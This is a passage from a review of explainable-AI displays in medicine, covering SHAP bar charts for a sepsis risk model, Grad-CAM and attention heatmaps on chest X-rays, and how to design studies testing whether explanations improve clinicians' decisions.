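If the screen shows only the longest bars, it should include another bar for the combined contribution of all the other inputs. Otherwise, the visible bars wouldn't add up to the prediction and the reader wouldn't know why. Twenty hidden inputs that each add 0.05 would add 1.0 in total, more than the example patient's respiratory rate does. A list of the longest bars can also leave out every input that lowers the risk, so showing the largest few in each direction keeps some of the evidence against sepsis in view.

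Grouping inputs shortens the display without dropping any of them, because SHAP values can be added together. Systolic, diastolic and mean pressure can share a bar called "blood pressure". The final display by Barda and colleagues groups inputs this way and shows the individual ones when the user hovers over a group. But opposite effects can cancel. If one pressure adds 0.6 and another subtracts 0.6, the group's bar has no length and blood pressure seems not to matter. A small mark could show that a group contains large effects in both directions.

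### Measured values, normal ranges and colour

Each bar needs the patient's measurement beside it, because "lactate" alone could mean a high result, a low one or a missing one. In *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025), 20 surgeons and anaesthetists who helped design a tool for predicting complications made the same point. They found "obesity" inadequate without the patient's body mass index, and "diabetes" inadequate without a measure of how well the patient controls it. They also complained that hospital records are often out of date or incomplete. If the screen shows the value and the time of measurement, a doctor can notice that a respiratory rate recorded as 28 was really 18, or that the lactate result is nine hours old.

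Adding normal ranges to the plot also helps. One of the heart-failure nurses whom Haas and colleagues interviewed said they would make the SHAP plot complete. But the bar is measured against the average ward patient, who is ill. A respiratory rate of 21 is just above the usual adult range of about 12 to 20, yet on a ward where the average is 24, its bar could still show it lowering the predicted risk. The screen should therefore mark abnormal values separately from the direction of the bar, and a short note could explain why the two sometimes conflict.

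Clinicians can easily misread the colours in SHAP plots. Ward staff are used to red for abnormal results, but SHAP plots usually use red or pink for any input that raises the prediction, even a normal one. In many beeswarm plots, red instead marks a high measurement, whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Red and green are a poor pair because many people can't tell them apart. Plus and minus signs, together with bars that point in opposite directions, show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction without relying on colour.

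### Changes over time

Clinicians often care more about how a measurement is changing than about its current value. A cardiologist interviewed by Haas and colleagues said that for several blood results "the trajectory matters more than a single value". Another said that he learned little from a risk of 83%, but that he would call the patient at once if the risk had risen tenfold.

Words are enough for a simple trend, as when Barda and colleagues describe one blood result in their display as having increased since its lowest value. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) links each bar to a timeline of the underlying measurements, so a doctor can move from the explanation to the raw record. Other designs plot the explanation itself over time. *Interpretable recurrent neural network models for dynamic prediction*, a study of patients coming off a ventilator, plots a risk line with red bars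 above it and blue bars below it for the main inputs at each moment. The inputs appear as code numbers that readers must look up in a table, which may be acceptable in a journal but would be tiresome at the bedside.

A measurement's bar can also change over time when the measurement itself hasn't. If nobody has repeated the lactate test since midnight, its bar can still grow from +1.0 to +1.2 when the patient's breathing speeds up, because SHAP splits the joint effect of lactate and breathing rate between them. A nurse who sees the bar grow might think a new lactate result has come in. Yadav and Subbian (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* that several common attribution methods struggle to handle prediction targets that change over time and to keep attributions smooth from one moment to the next.

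A different baseline may answer the clinician's question more directly. Suppose the example patient's risk was 12% six hours ago. The developer could use the patient's measurements from that time as the reference and draw bars from 12% to 35%. This plot would show what has changed since then, while the usual one shows how the patient differs from the ward. The heading has to state which comparison the bars show.

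### Inputs that clinicians recognise and can act on

Drawing a SHAP plot better doesn't help if readers don't understand its inputs. In one study, interviewers spoke to 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy who dealt with cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can kill people with lung cancer. They showed them a SHAP plot for an imaginary patient, from a planned tool that looks for early cachexia in scans. Seven clinicians considered an explanation essential for such a tool, and four called it nice to have. But the clinicians had limited familiarity with the inputs on the plot. Only a minority said they could use them in a meaningful way, and these were specialists in nuclear medicine, not the clinicians who would treat the patient.

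Renaming the inputs would not have closed that gap, because treating doctors don't normally work with measurements of this kind. A hospital could give the plot to the imaging specialists, who can notice when it looks wrong, and give the treating doctors the risk and a plain summary. The sepsis model is an easier case because every nurse on the ward knows what lactate and respiratory rate are.

Clinicians also ask for inputs that they can act on, but a prediction can be useful without them. The ALS tool uses the patient's age at onset, how much trouble the patient has breathing when lying flat, and the carer's employment before they became a carer. Nobody can change the age or the past employment, but the prediction can still prompt a conversation about support. A more worrying mistake is to change an input only to improve the prediction. After seeing the heart-failure plot, one cardiologist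 told Haas and colleagues that he would factor it into drug doses and look into problems such as anaemia. Looking for anaemia is reasonable, but adjusting a dose just to shorten a bar on the plot would be like lowering a patient's lactate without treating the sepsis.

### Detail on request and generated text

Different readers want different amounts of detail, which is a good reason to show the explanation in layers. The ward list could show the risk and the two main inputs, and a click could open the full plot with measured values and trends. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* used a layered design. Its evaluation suggested that nurses prefer brief information they can act on, while doctors benefit from finer detail. Anything a clinician needs to know to avoid a mistake, such as "lactate not measured",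 belongs in the top layer, because many people will never open the next one.

Generated text can come from a template or a language model. A template fills in the inputs, values and directions from the SHAP calculation, so it can't add a reason that the calculation doesn't contain. The text will sound repetitive, but that matters little on a ward. A language model writes more naturally but might add that the patient's fast breathing "suggests a chest infection", even though the sepsis model has no information about the source of an infection. A developer who uses a language model should at least check automatically that every input, value and direction in the text matches the plot.

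The numbers in a faithful template can still mislead. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested written explanations of a British tool that estimates cancer risk. One invented patient had a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%, age by 28.743% and indigestion by 22.111%. The text also gave figures for three more inputs. The six figures add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times the whole risk.

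The software was working correctly. The text used Occlusion-1, which replaces one input at a time with the value of a healthy 40-year-old and records how far the risk falls. Because the inputs reinforce one another, these reductions overlap and shouldn't be added together. Few readers would guess this from the sentence. The three decimal places also suggest a precision that no risk model has.

### Can clinicians read the bars?

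The best result for SHAP comes from Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 30 US clinicians, half of them nurses, a sepsis tool's screen with and without SHAP values, using real patients' data. Each clinician made eight assessments, and together they read the screen correctly in 235 of 240. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values, and in every assessment they reported that the values helped them understand how the algorithm reached its result.

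The abstract doesn't state what counted as a correct reading, which matters because finding the longest bar is much easier than explaining what its length measures. It also doesn't state who paid for the study, which matters because several authors, including Watson, have worked for Prenosis. Prenosis makes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which is evidently the tool in the study and which MedTech Dive describes as the first AI tool for sepsis that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. The result may well be sound, but it needs repeating by people with no stake in the product.

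Rago and colleagues gave 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students four invented cases each, two with a SHAP chart and two with an Occlusion-1 explanation, shown as either a chart or text. Among the students, 86% correctly named the most important input in at least three of the four cases.

The students then had to choose the right description of the percentages from four options. For SHAP, they were right about a quarter of the time, about as often as guessing would be, even though a note beside the chart explained the percentages. The estimate is imprecise, since anything from 11% to 47% would fit the data. For Occlusion-1, they were right about 39% of the time, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two methods.

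The researchers acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. One wrong option described the percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the input. A student who chose that option for a SHAP chart had roughly the right idea, since SHAP does divide up a difference in risk. Still, a reader who can rank the bars but can't say what they measure will struggle to notice when a display uses misleading units.

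Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than the method behind it, and suggest that people prefer text to charts. The evidence for this is weaker among the medical students. They rated the Occlusion-1 text as easier to understand than the SHAP chart, but those differ in both method and format. The study had no SHAP text because the researchers could not find a simple sentence that would represent SHAP fairly. When text and chart used the same method, only the members of the public clearly found the text easier. The students rated the two about equally, although their sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

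### When the favourite is not the clearest

Clinicians' preference for a plot is a poor indicator of how well they understand it. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* summarises a survey by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026), who compared three ways of drawing SHAP values over time. Their model used six hours of measurements to predict whether a patient in intensive care would need a breathing tube within the next hour. They recruited 206 clinicians online and showed them a force plot, a bar chart and a "heatmap". The heatmap was a coloured display combining measurements with their SHAP values, not an overlay on a scan.

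| Format | Preferred by | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP heatmap | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

The heatmap was the most popular format, but clinicians understood it least well. They may have liked having the measurements and the SHAP values in one place, and may read the display better with practice. The survey had only seven comprehension questions for all three formats, so the heatmap's questions may also have been harder. But a developer who had asked only which format clinicians preferred would have chosen the one they misread most, without knowing there was a problem.

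In interviews, Haas and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They compared a SHAP bar plot with a table of changes that would alter the prediction and with a short rule such as "if these results are above these levels, the risk is high". Most participants preferred the SHAP plot, but it confused seven people at first, compared with six for the table and four for the rule. Readers of the table tended to mistake separate scenarios for steps to follow in order. A brief explanation cleared up the confusion about the SHAP plot, so a short introduction for new staff may help more than another redesign.

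Haas and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons, with ten and eleven clinicians, in which clinicians preferred SHAP because it seemed simple or easy to interpret. Clinicians have therefore liked SHAP bars fairly consistently, although all these samples are small. Ten of the 15 participants in the heart-failure study also said the plot agreed with their own clinical reasoning, which probably made it more appealing.

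Reading the plot correctly is also different from judging whether the model is right. A nurse could get full marks in any of these studies without knowing about the example patient's salbutamol. A hospital that tests its own display could add a question the display can't answer, such as "Could something other than sepsis explain this lactate?" Staff who look for the answer in the bars can read the plot but haven't learned when to check other information about the patient.

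## Heatmaps on medical images

Suppose the example patient has a chest X-ray, and a second invented model gives pneumonia a probability of 70%. A SHAP plot can list lactate and respiratory rate, but an X-ray has many thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Developers therefore usually show the attribution as a heatmap. Many heatmaps use a method that *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced for ordinary photographs, such as pictures of cats and dogs.

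### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM explains convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image in many layers. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's learned pattern is present. The rest of the network turns the maps into a score for each diagnosis. To explain the pneumonia score, the software takes five steps:

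1. It runs the X-ray through the network and keeps the last layer's feature maps.
2. It calculates a gradient for every cell of every map, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, so that each map has a single weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero.
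5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray, turns the numbers into colours and lays them over the image.

Steps 3 and 4 as formulas are:

weight of map k = average over all cells of ∂(pneumonia score) / ∂(value of map k in the cell)

heat in a cell = max(0, Σ weight of map k × value of map k in the cell)

This invented example shows the arithmetic with two maps, though a real network has hundreds. Map A responds to hazy white patches and has a weight of +0.5, while map B responds to sharp edges and has a weight of −0.3.

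| Region | Map A | Map B | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right lung | 4 | 1 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| Upper left lung | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the heart | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The overlay is coarse because it is enlarged from a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 35 cm wide each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. Some newer networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, which would make each cell 5 cm wide. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob, so the blob's outline comes from the blending and not from anything in the lung. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers were much worse at distinguishing one answer from another.

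The averaging in step 3 can also put colour in the wrong place. If a hazy patch raises the pneumonia score in the lung but not over the shoulder, Grad-CAM still applies the same average weight to both and may colour the shoulder. This doesn't happen in networks that average each map before a final weighted sum, because the gradient is the same in every cell of a given map.

### Where, but not what or why

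A red patch over the patient's lower right lung shows the doctor where to look, but not whether the model responded to infected lung, fluid, a collapsed segment or a monitoring lead across the chest. For example, thick mucus in an asthma attack can block an airway and collapse part of the lung, which also looks white on an X-ray, and the heatmap could be the same as for pneumonia. The heatmap also doesn't show why the patch counts towards pneumonia. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably fill in both the finding and the reason without noticing that they are missing from the heatmap.

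*Deep Learning Applied to Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, which describes a model that finds bleeding on head scans, warns against confusing the region the model based its decision on with the location of the bleed. A model could correctly detect a bleed from a shift in the surrounding brain, and a faithful heatmap would then mark the shift rather than the bleed.

Grad-CAM also discards evidence against the diagnosis when it sets negative totals to zero, so it has no equivalent of the downward blood pressure bar in the SHAP plot.

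### Randomisation tests

A heatmap can look convincing just because it follows the shapes in the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. A method whose heatmaps stay much the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned.

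Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed. Guided Backprop, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients, another common method, fell in between. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

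*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop marked that object and passed. Passing shows that the heatmap depends on the model, but not that it marks the regions the model used.

Researchers still often judge heatmaps by eye. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from images the model had classified correctly, so the review can't show whether heatmaps look less plausible when the model is wrong. A clinician would need to know that before being reassured by a plausible heatmap.

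### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They compared the heatmaps with marks drawn by experts. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease and a single "average" mask made from all the marks in the training and validation data. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every pixel inside the marked region is hotter than every pixel outside it.

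| What produced the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the X-ray on the screen. Only XRAI scored higher than the average mask for both diseases. Grad-CAM was not significantly different from the mask for pneumothorax and scored lower for pneumonia. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both data sets, so no method did well on every test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test here but had failed it in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, which supports the objection that the test's result depends on the task.

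Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the heatmaps for the same X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, the most repeatable heatmap method scored 0.64 for pneumothorax, while networks trained to locate pneumothorax scored 0.98. A routine software update could therefore move the red patch on an old X-ray even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

The locating networks had an advantage, because they learned from experts' marks while the classifiers learned only whether each image showed the disease. A low score can also mean either that the heatmap misrepresents the model or that it accurately shows the model used something outside the diseased area, and outlines alone can't establish which.

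Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, extended the comparison to seven methods and ten findings, and had other radiologists mark the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap was widest for small or complex-shaped findings, where a tired doctor is most likely to want help.

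### Newer models that answer in words

Many recent imaging models are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Their heatmaps often show "attention", the weight the model gives each part of the image while it writes. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these maps mark the regions that affect the model's answer. They greyed out one square of a chest X-ray at a time, typically 256 squares in all, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared these drops with the heatmap.

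For three versions of Google's MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On a second data set, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The heatmaps were therefore close to useless as a guide to what changed the answer, though the results don't show that they were reliably backwards. A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the question. Its heatmaps did not reveal that it barely used the X-ray.

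The base version of MedGemma relied more on the finding than its heatmaps suggested. The boxes that radiologists had drawn around the finding contained 9% of the model's attention, but they accounted for 15% of the total effect that covering squares of the image had on its output.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no heatmap from a vision-language model put more than 22% of its colour inside radiologists' outlines, and contrast this with two older X-ray classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps passed. That contrast is weak because one of the classifiers put only 21% inside the outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma map. The covering test is stronger evidence against the newer heatmaps.

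The Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes a study from Hyderabad which found that the average-mask problem persists. The researchers compared heatmaps from four vision-language models with simple anatomical templates. On typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates. Two models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, clearly located the disease in the particular image, but only on unusual cases. A developer can repeat this test with little effort by scoring heatmaps on patients with disease in unexpected places.

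Models that name a location directly have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position but struggled when the position varied. Most of the models in these tests are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

### Colours, cut-offs and outlines

Software often scales the colours so that the highest value in each image is red. A patient with a pneumonia risk of 3%, whose grid values are all a tenth of the example patient's, would then get the same red patch. A fixed scale for all patients avoids this, as it does for SHAP bars. The screen can also leave out the heatmap when the risk is below the alert threshold.

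The size of the coloured patch depends on the cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around areas with at least 15% of the maximum heat. With the values in the table above, that cut-off is 0.26, so both the lower right and the upper left lung would be coloured. A cut-off at half the maximum would colour only the lower right. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which covers tuberculosis screening, instead shows regions at or above the 70th percentile of activation. A percentile cut-off colours a similar share of every image, including the X-ray of a healthy person. The developer should use the same rule for all patients and should not adjust it to make the pictures look right.

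A solid overlay hides the greys a radiologist needs to examine. An outline leaves them visible but suggests a precise boundary, which a grid of 2.5 cm cells can't supply. For Grad-CAM, a faint single-colour overlay labelled "approximate area" conveys the imprecision better, while an outline suits a model trained to draw one. Tighter highlighting is not always better. In the Hyderabad study, MAIRA-2's highlighted areas overlapped more with the regions radiologists had marked, yet two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps higher. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports the researchers' explanation that doctors may want to see the surrounding area to judge how far the disease extends.

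Every overlay needs a switch to hide it. If the overlay is off by default, the doctor can read the plain X-ray first, but has to click once more to see the heatmap.

### Detectors, similar cases and named features

If the aim is to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a model trained to do that. A detector draws a box around the suspected disease, and a segmentation model marks its pixels. The doctor can check either output against the image, and the hospital can measure how often it is right. Training such a model takes far more work because experts have to mark the disease by hand. ICT&health's *Dataset leert AI de afwijkingen op CT-scans aan te wijzen* describes a public CT data set for which doctors and students spent more than a year marking over 16,000 findings in 3,142 scans.

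But a separate detector doesn't explain the classifier. The classifier could base its 70% on a monitoring lead while the detector correctly outlines a hazy patch, and together they would look like a well-founded diagnosis. The outline should therefore be labelled "suspected area", not "reason for the prediction". Commercial products already use location displays. Novak et al. (2026) show one for head scans that lists the abnormalities found and presents the relevant slices with an overlay.

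Another option is to show past images that the model treats as similar, with their confirmed diagnoses. The doctor can compare whole images, but has to guess which similarities the model used. Named clinical features come closest to providing what a heatmap leaves out, which is what the model detected in the highlighted area. Given a description such as "hazy white area in the lower right lung, air-filled airways visible inside it", the doctor knows what to look for and has a reason to doubt the prediction if they can't find those airways.

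### What happened when clinicians used them

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and that they took 25% less time. They always read the scans without heatmaps first, so part of both improvements may come from having already seen the images.

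Larger experiments with marks on the image also found benefits. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the researchers varied whether the advice came with a mark on the X-ray and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Marks on correct advice helped the non-radiologists, but the radiologists were already accurate on most cases and had little room to improve. Some of the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, so the marks were evidently pointers to the finding rather than heatmaps computed from a network.

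In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants look for bleeding in 50 patients' head scans under each of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

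The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and Yesil's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) summarises the published figures. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who is right on 80% of scans unaided would be right on about 88% with this advice. Part of this gain comes from the prediction itself, so 1.84 overstates what the annotations add. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds, which was not significant.

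Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. That depends partly on how often the AI is right, which was 80% of the time in their study. At that rate, the AI would be right on 40 of 50 scans and wrong on 10. If readers rejected 10% of the correct advice and followed 30% of the wrong advice, they would make four errors by rejecting correct advice and three by following wrong advice, even though they would be three times as likely to err when the AI was wrong.

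Other experiments found no benefit or some harm. In the breast ultrasound experiment described earlier, clinicians were less accurate when the display marked the tumour. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a 2026 dermatology experiment did best with the prediction alone.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) tested 220 physicians on chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, explained by either marked regions of the image or similar past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. By these figures, marked regions give better results overall unless the AI is wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. But physicians accepted advice with marked regions faster,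 whether or not it was correct.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested a model that names the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and marks where they are. Among 116 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy rates for melanomas and harmless moles) was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with predictions and 73.2% with predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant, although confidence and trust rose. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over predictions alone.

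LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen* describes a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists in which written reasoning had a larger effect. Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step account of image features, clinical clues and reasons to exclude other diagnoses were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of possible diagnoses helped less, and radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions from a list. The account may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a radiologist can check each feature it names against the scan.

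## Testing whether clinicians decide better

Testing whether a display improves decisions requires comparing the decisions clinicians make with and without it, because a display can be accurate, faithful and easy to read without improving them. Most researchers use vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or pictured cases instead of live patients. This lets every participant see the same cases, and no patient is harmed if the AI's advice is wrong.

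### Designing the test

To test the sepsis display, a team needs at least three versions of each case:

- the patient's records without AI;
- the records with the risk score;
- the records with the risk score and the SHAP plot.

The team can measure the effect of the prediction by comparing results with no AI and with the score alone, and the effect of the explanation by comparing the score alone with the score plus the plot. Without the score-only version, the team couldn't separate the two effects, which was the problem with the Prescience study.

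Another version can test whether clinicians respond to AI in particular or to any extra information. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) included such a version, in which intensive-care doctors saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.

Researchers should show each clinician a given case only once, and randomize both the version shown and the order of the cases. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) did not randomize either one. Its 23 participants all judged five patients with a risk score, then five different patients with the score and an explanation, in the same order. Any change between the two halves could come from the explanation, the patients, practice or boredom. Boredom is possible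 because nine participants finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, when it was meant to take about 30.

Some of the AI's advice in the test cases has to be wrong, because otherwise a clinician could get full marks by following it blindly. If the AI is right for about 80% of real patients, 6 of 30 test cases should contain wrong advice. A team can include more wrong advice to measure the response to errors more precisely, but participants may notice and become warier than they would be on the ward. The team should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

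For a risk score, the team must also define "wrong", since one patient's outcome cannot show that a figure of 35% was wrong. It could ask a panel of experts with the full record what they would do, and count the advice as wrong if it leads to a different action from theirs. The asthma patient who has had repeated salbutamol would be a good test case, with the drug mentioned in the notes but not on the plot.

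Asking clinicians for a decision before and after they see the advice shows who changed their mind. This matters because a nurse who would have called the doctor anyway gains nothing from the alert. But asking for a decision before showing the advice differs from work on a ward, where the score is often on the screen before anyone has formed a view. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before a doctor's first hypotheses and did little if they came later. A before-and-after test may therefore underestimate the display's influence, whether good or bad. The team can check by showing some participants the advice from the start.

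For every decision, the team should record whether it was right, how long it took and how confident the clinician was. They should compare confidence in right and wrong decisions, because a display that raises confidence equally in both doesn't help clinicians tell them apart. Time matters because 30 extra seconds on each of 60 alerts adds up to half an hour. Satisfaction is worth asking about too, because staff may ignore a display that annoys them, but it can't replace the other measures.

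Small tests are likely to miss useful effects. If a SHAP plot raises the share of right decisions from 75% to 80%, a team needs about 1,100 decisions with the plot and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming all the decisions are independent. With 25 clinicians, that is 88 cases each, plus any cases they decide without AI. Comparing each clinician's decisions with and without the plot can reduce the number, but few doctors will complete even half as many.

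### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers often measure how far the clinician moves towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the AI advises 6, and the surgeon then orders 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. The surgeon has moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice. A value of 0 means the surgeon didn't change the order, and 1 means the surgeon adopted the advice. A negative value means the surgeon moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means the surgeon went past it.

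Whether 0.75 is good depends on how much blood the patient needed:

| Units needed | Error of the first order (2 units) | Error of the final order (5 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The weight of advice is 0.75 in every row, but the advice improved the order only in the first two rows. A display that raises the weight of advice moves clinicians closer to the AI's recommendation, which helps patients when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong.

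Weight of advice also has technical problems. If the surgeon's first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to drop cases in which the clinician and AI agree from the start. Near-agreement can produce extreme values. A surgeon who starts at 5, gets advice of 6 and orders 8 has a weight of advice of 3. Some researchers use unsigned distances, so a surgeon who responds to advice of 6 by cutting the order from 2 to 1 scores +0.25 instead of −0.25, as if the advice had persuaded them.

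*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* also accounts for correctness, by comparing the AI's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards the AI's estimate when it is closer to the truth than their own, or doesn't when it is further away. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and not moving towards a better one is under-reliance.

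Under this definition, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as over-reliance if that estimate is further off than the surgeon's, even when the move improves the order. For example, if the patient needs 3 units, the AI suggests 6 and the surgeon's first estimate is 2, a surgeon who moves to 3 is counted as over-relying on the AI despite getting the order right. A team that uses this measure should also report the size of the errors.

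### How far explanations move clinicians

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested explanations on the kind of decision in the example. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products for patients before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing the AI's advice, which came in three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with both a SHAP plot and a written clinical interpretation. Each format had six vignettes, and the order was varied to balance out practice effects.

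The table gives the average weight of advice by seniority, and usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100. Residents are doctors in specialist training, fellows are usually specialists in further training, and faculty are senior staff. Each p-value is from a test for any difference among the three formats.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
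| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Usability, everyone | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 | <0.001 |

By these averages, a senior doctor who first wanted 2 units and got advice of 6 would order about 3.4 units after seeing the result alone, 4.3 with SHAP, and 4.9 with SHAP and text. The faculty were the most sceptical at first but ended up about as persuaded as everyone else.

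The differences by seniority are uncertain. The published averages are consistent with a sample of 11 faculty, 9 fellows and 43 residents, so the lack of a significant effect among fellows is based on very few people. Fellows also followed the result more than the others did when it was shown alone. None of the p-values comes from a test of whether one level of seniority responded differently from another.

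The effect of explanations may also vary by department. Emergency doctors' weight of advice rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with SHAP and text. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant, even though the tool is meant for surgical patients. SHAP without the text barely changed it there (0.50).

According to the study's abstract, a clinical explanation increases acceptance more than the result alone or the result with SHAP. But the format with this explanation also included the SHAP plot, so the experiment can't show how well the text would work without the plot. Testing a format with only the result and the text would have settled this. If it had scored as high, developers could leave out the plot. The amount of material may also have helped persuade clinicians, which a test with equally long but uninformative text could check.

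The longer display at least didn't seem harder to use. Ratings of whether the system was unnecessarily complex were close to 2 out of 5 in all three formats, and ratings of confidence in using it rose from 2.75 with the bare result to 3.30 with SHAP and 3.49 with the added text.

The abstract lists acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability as outcomes. None of them measures whether the final order was right for the patient. If the AI advised two units too many, the format that clinicians liked most would also have led them to order the most unnecessary blood. The abstract also reports that trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance, but all four are measures of clinicians' approval.

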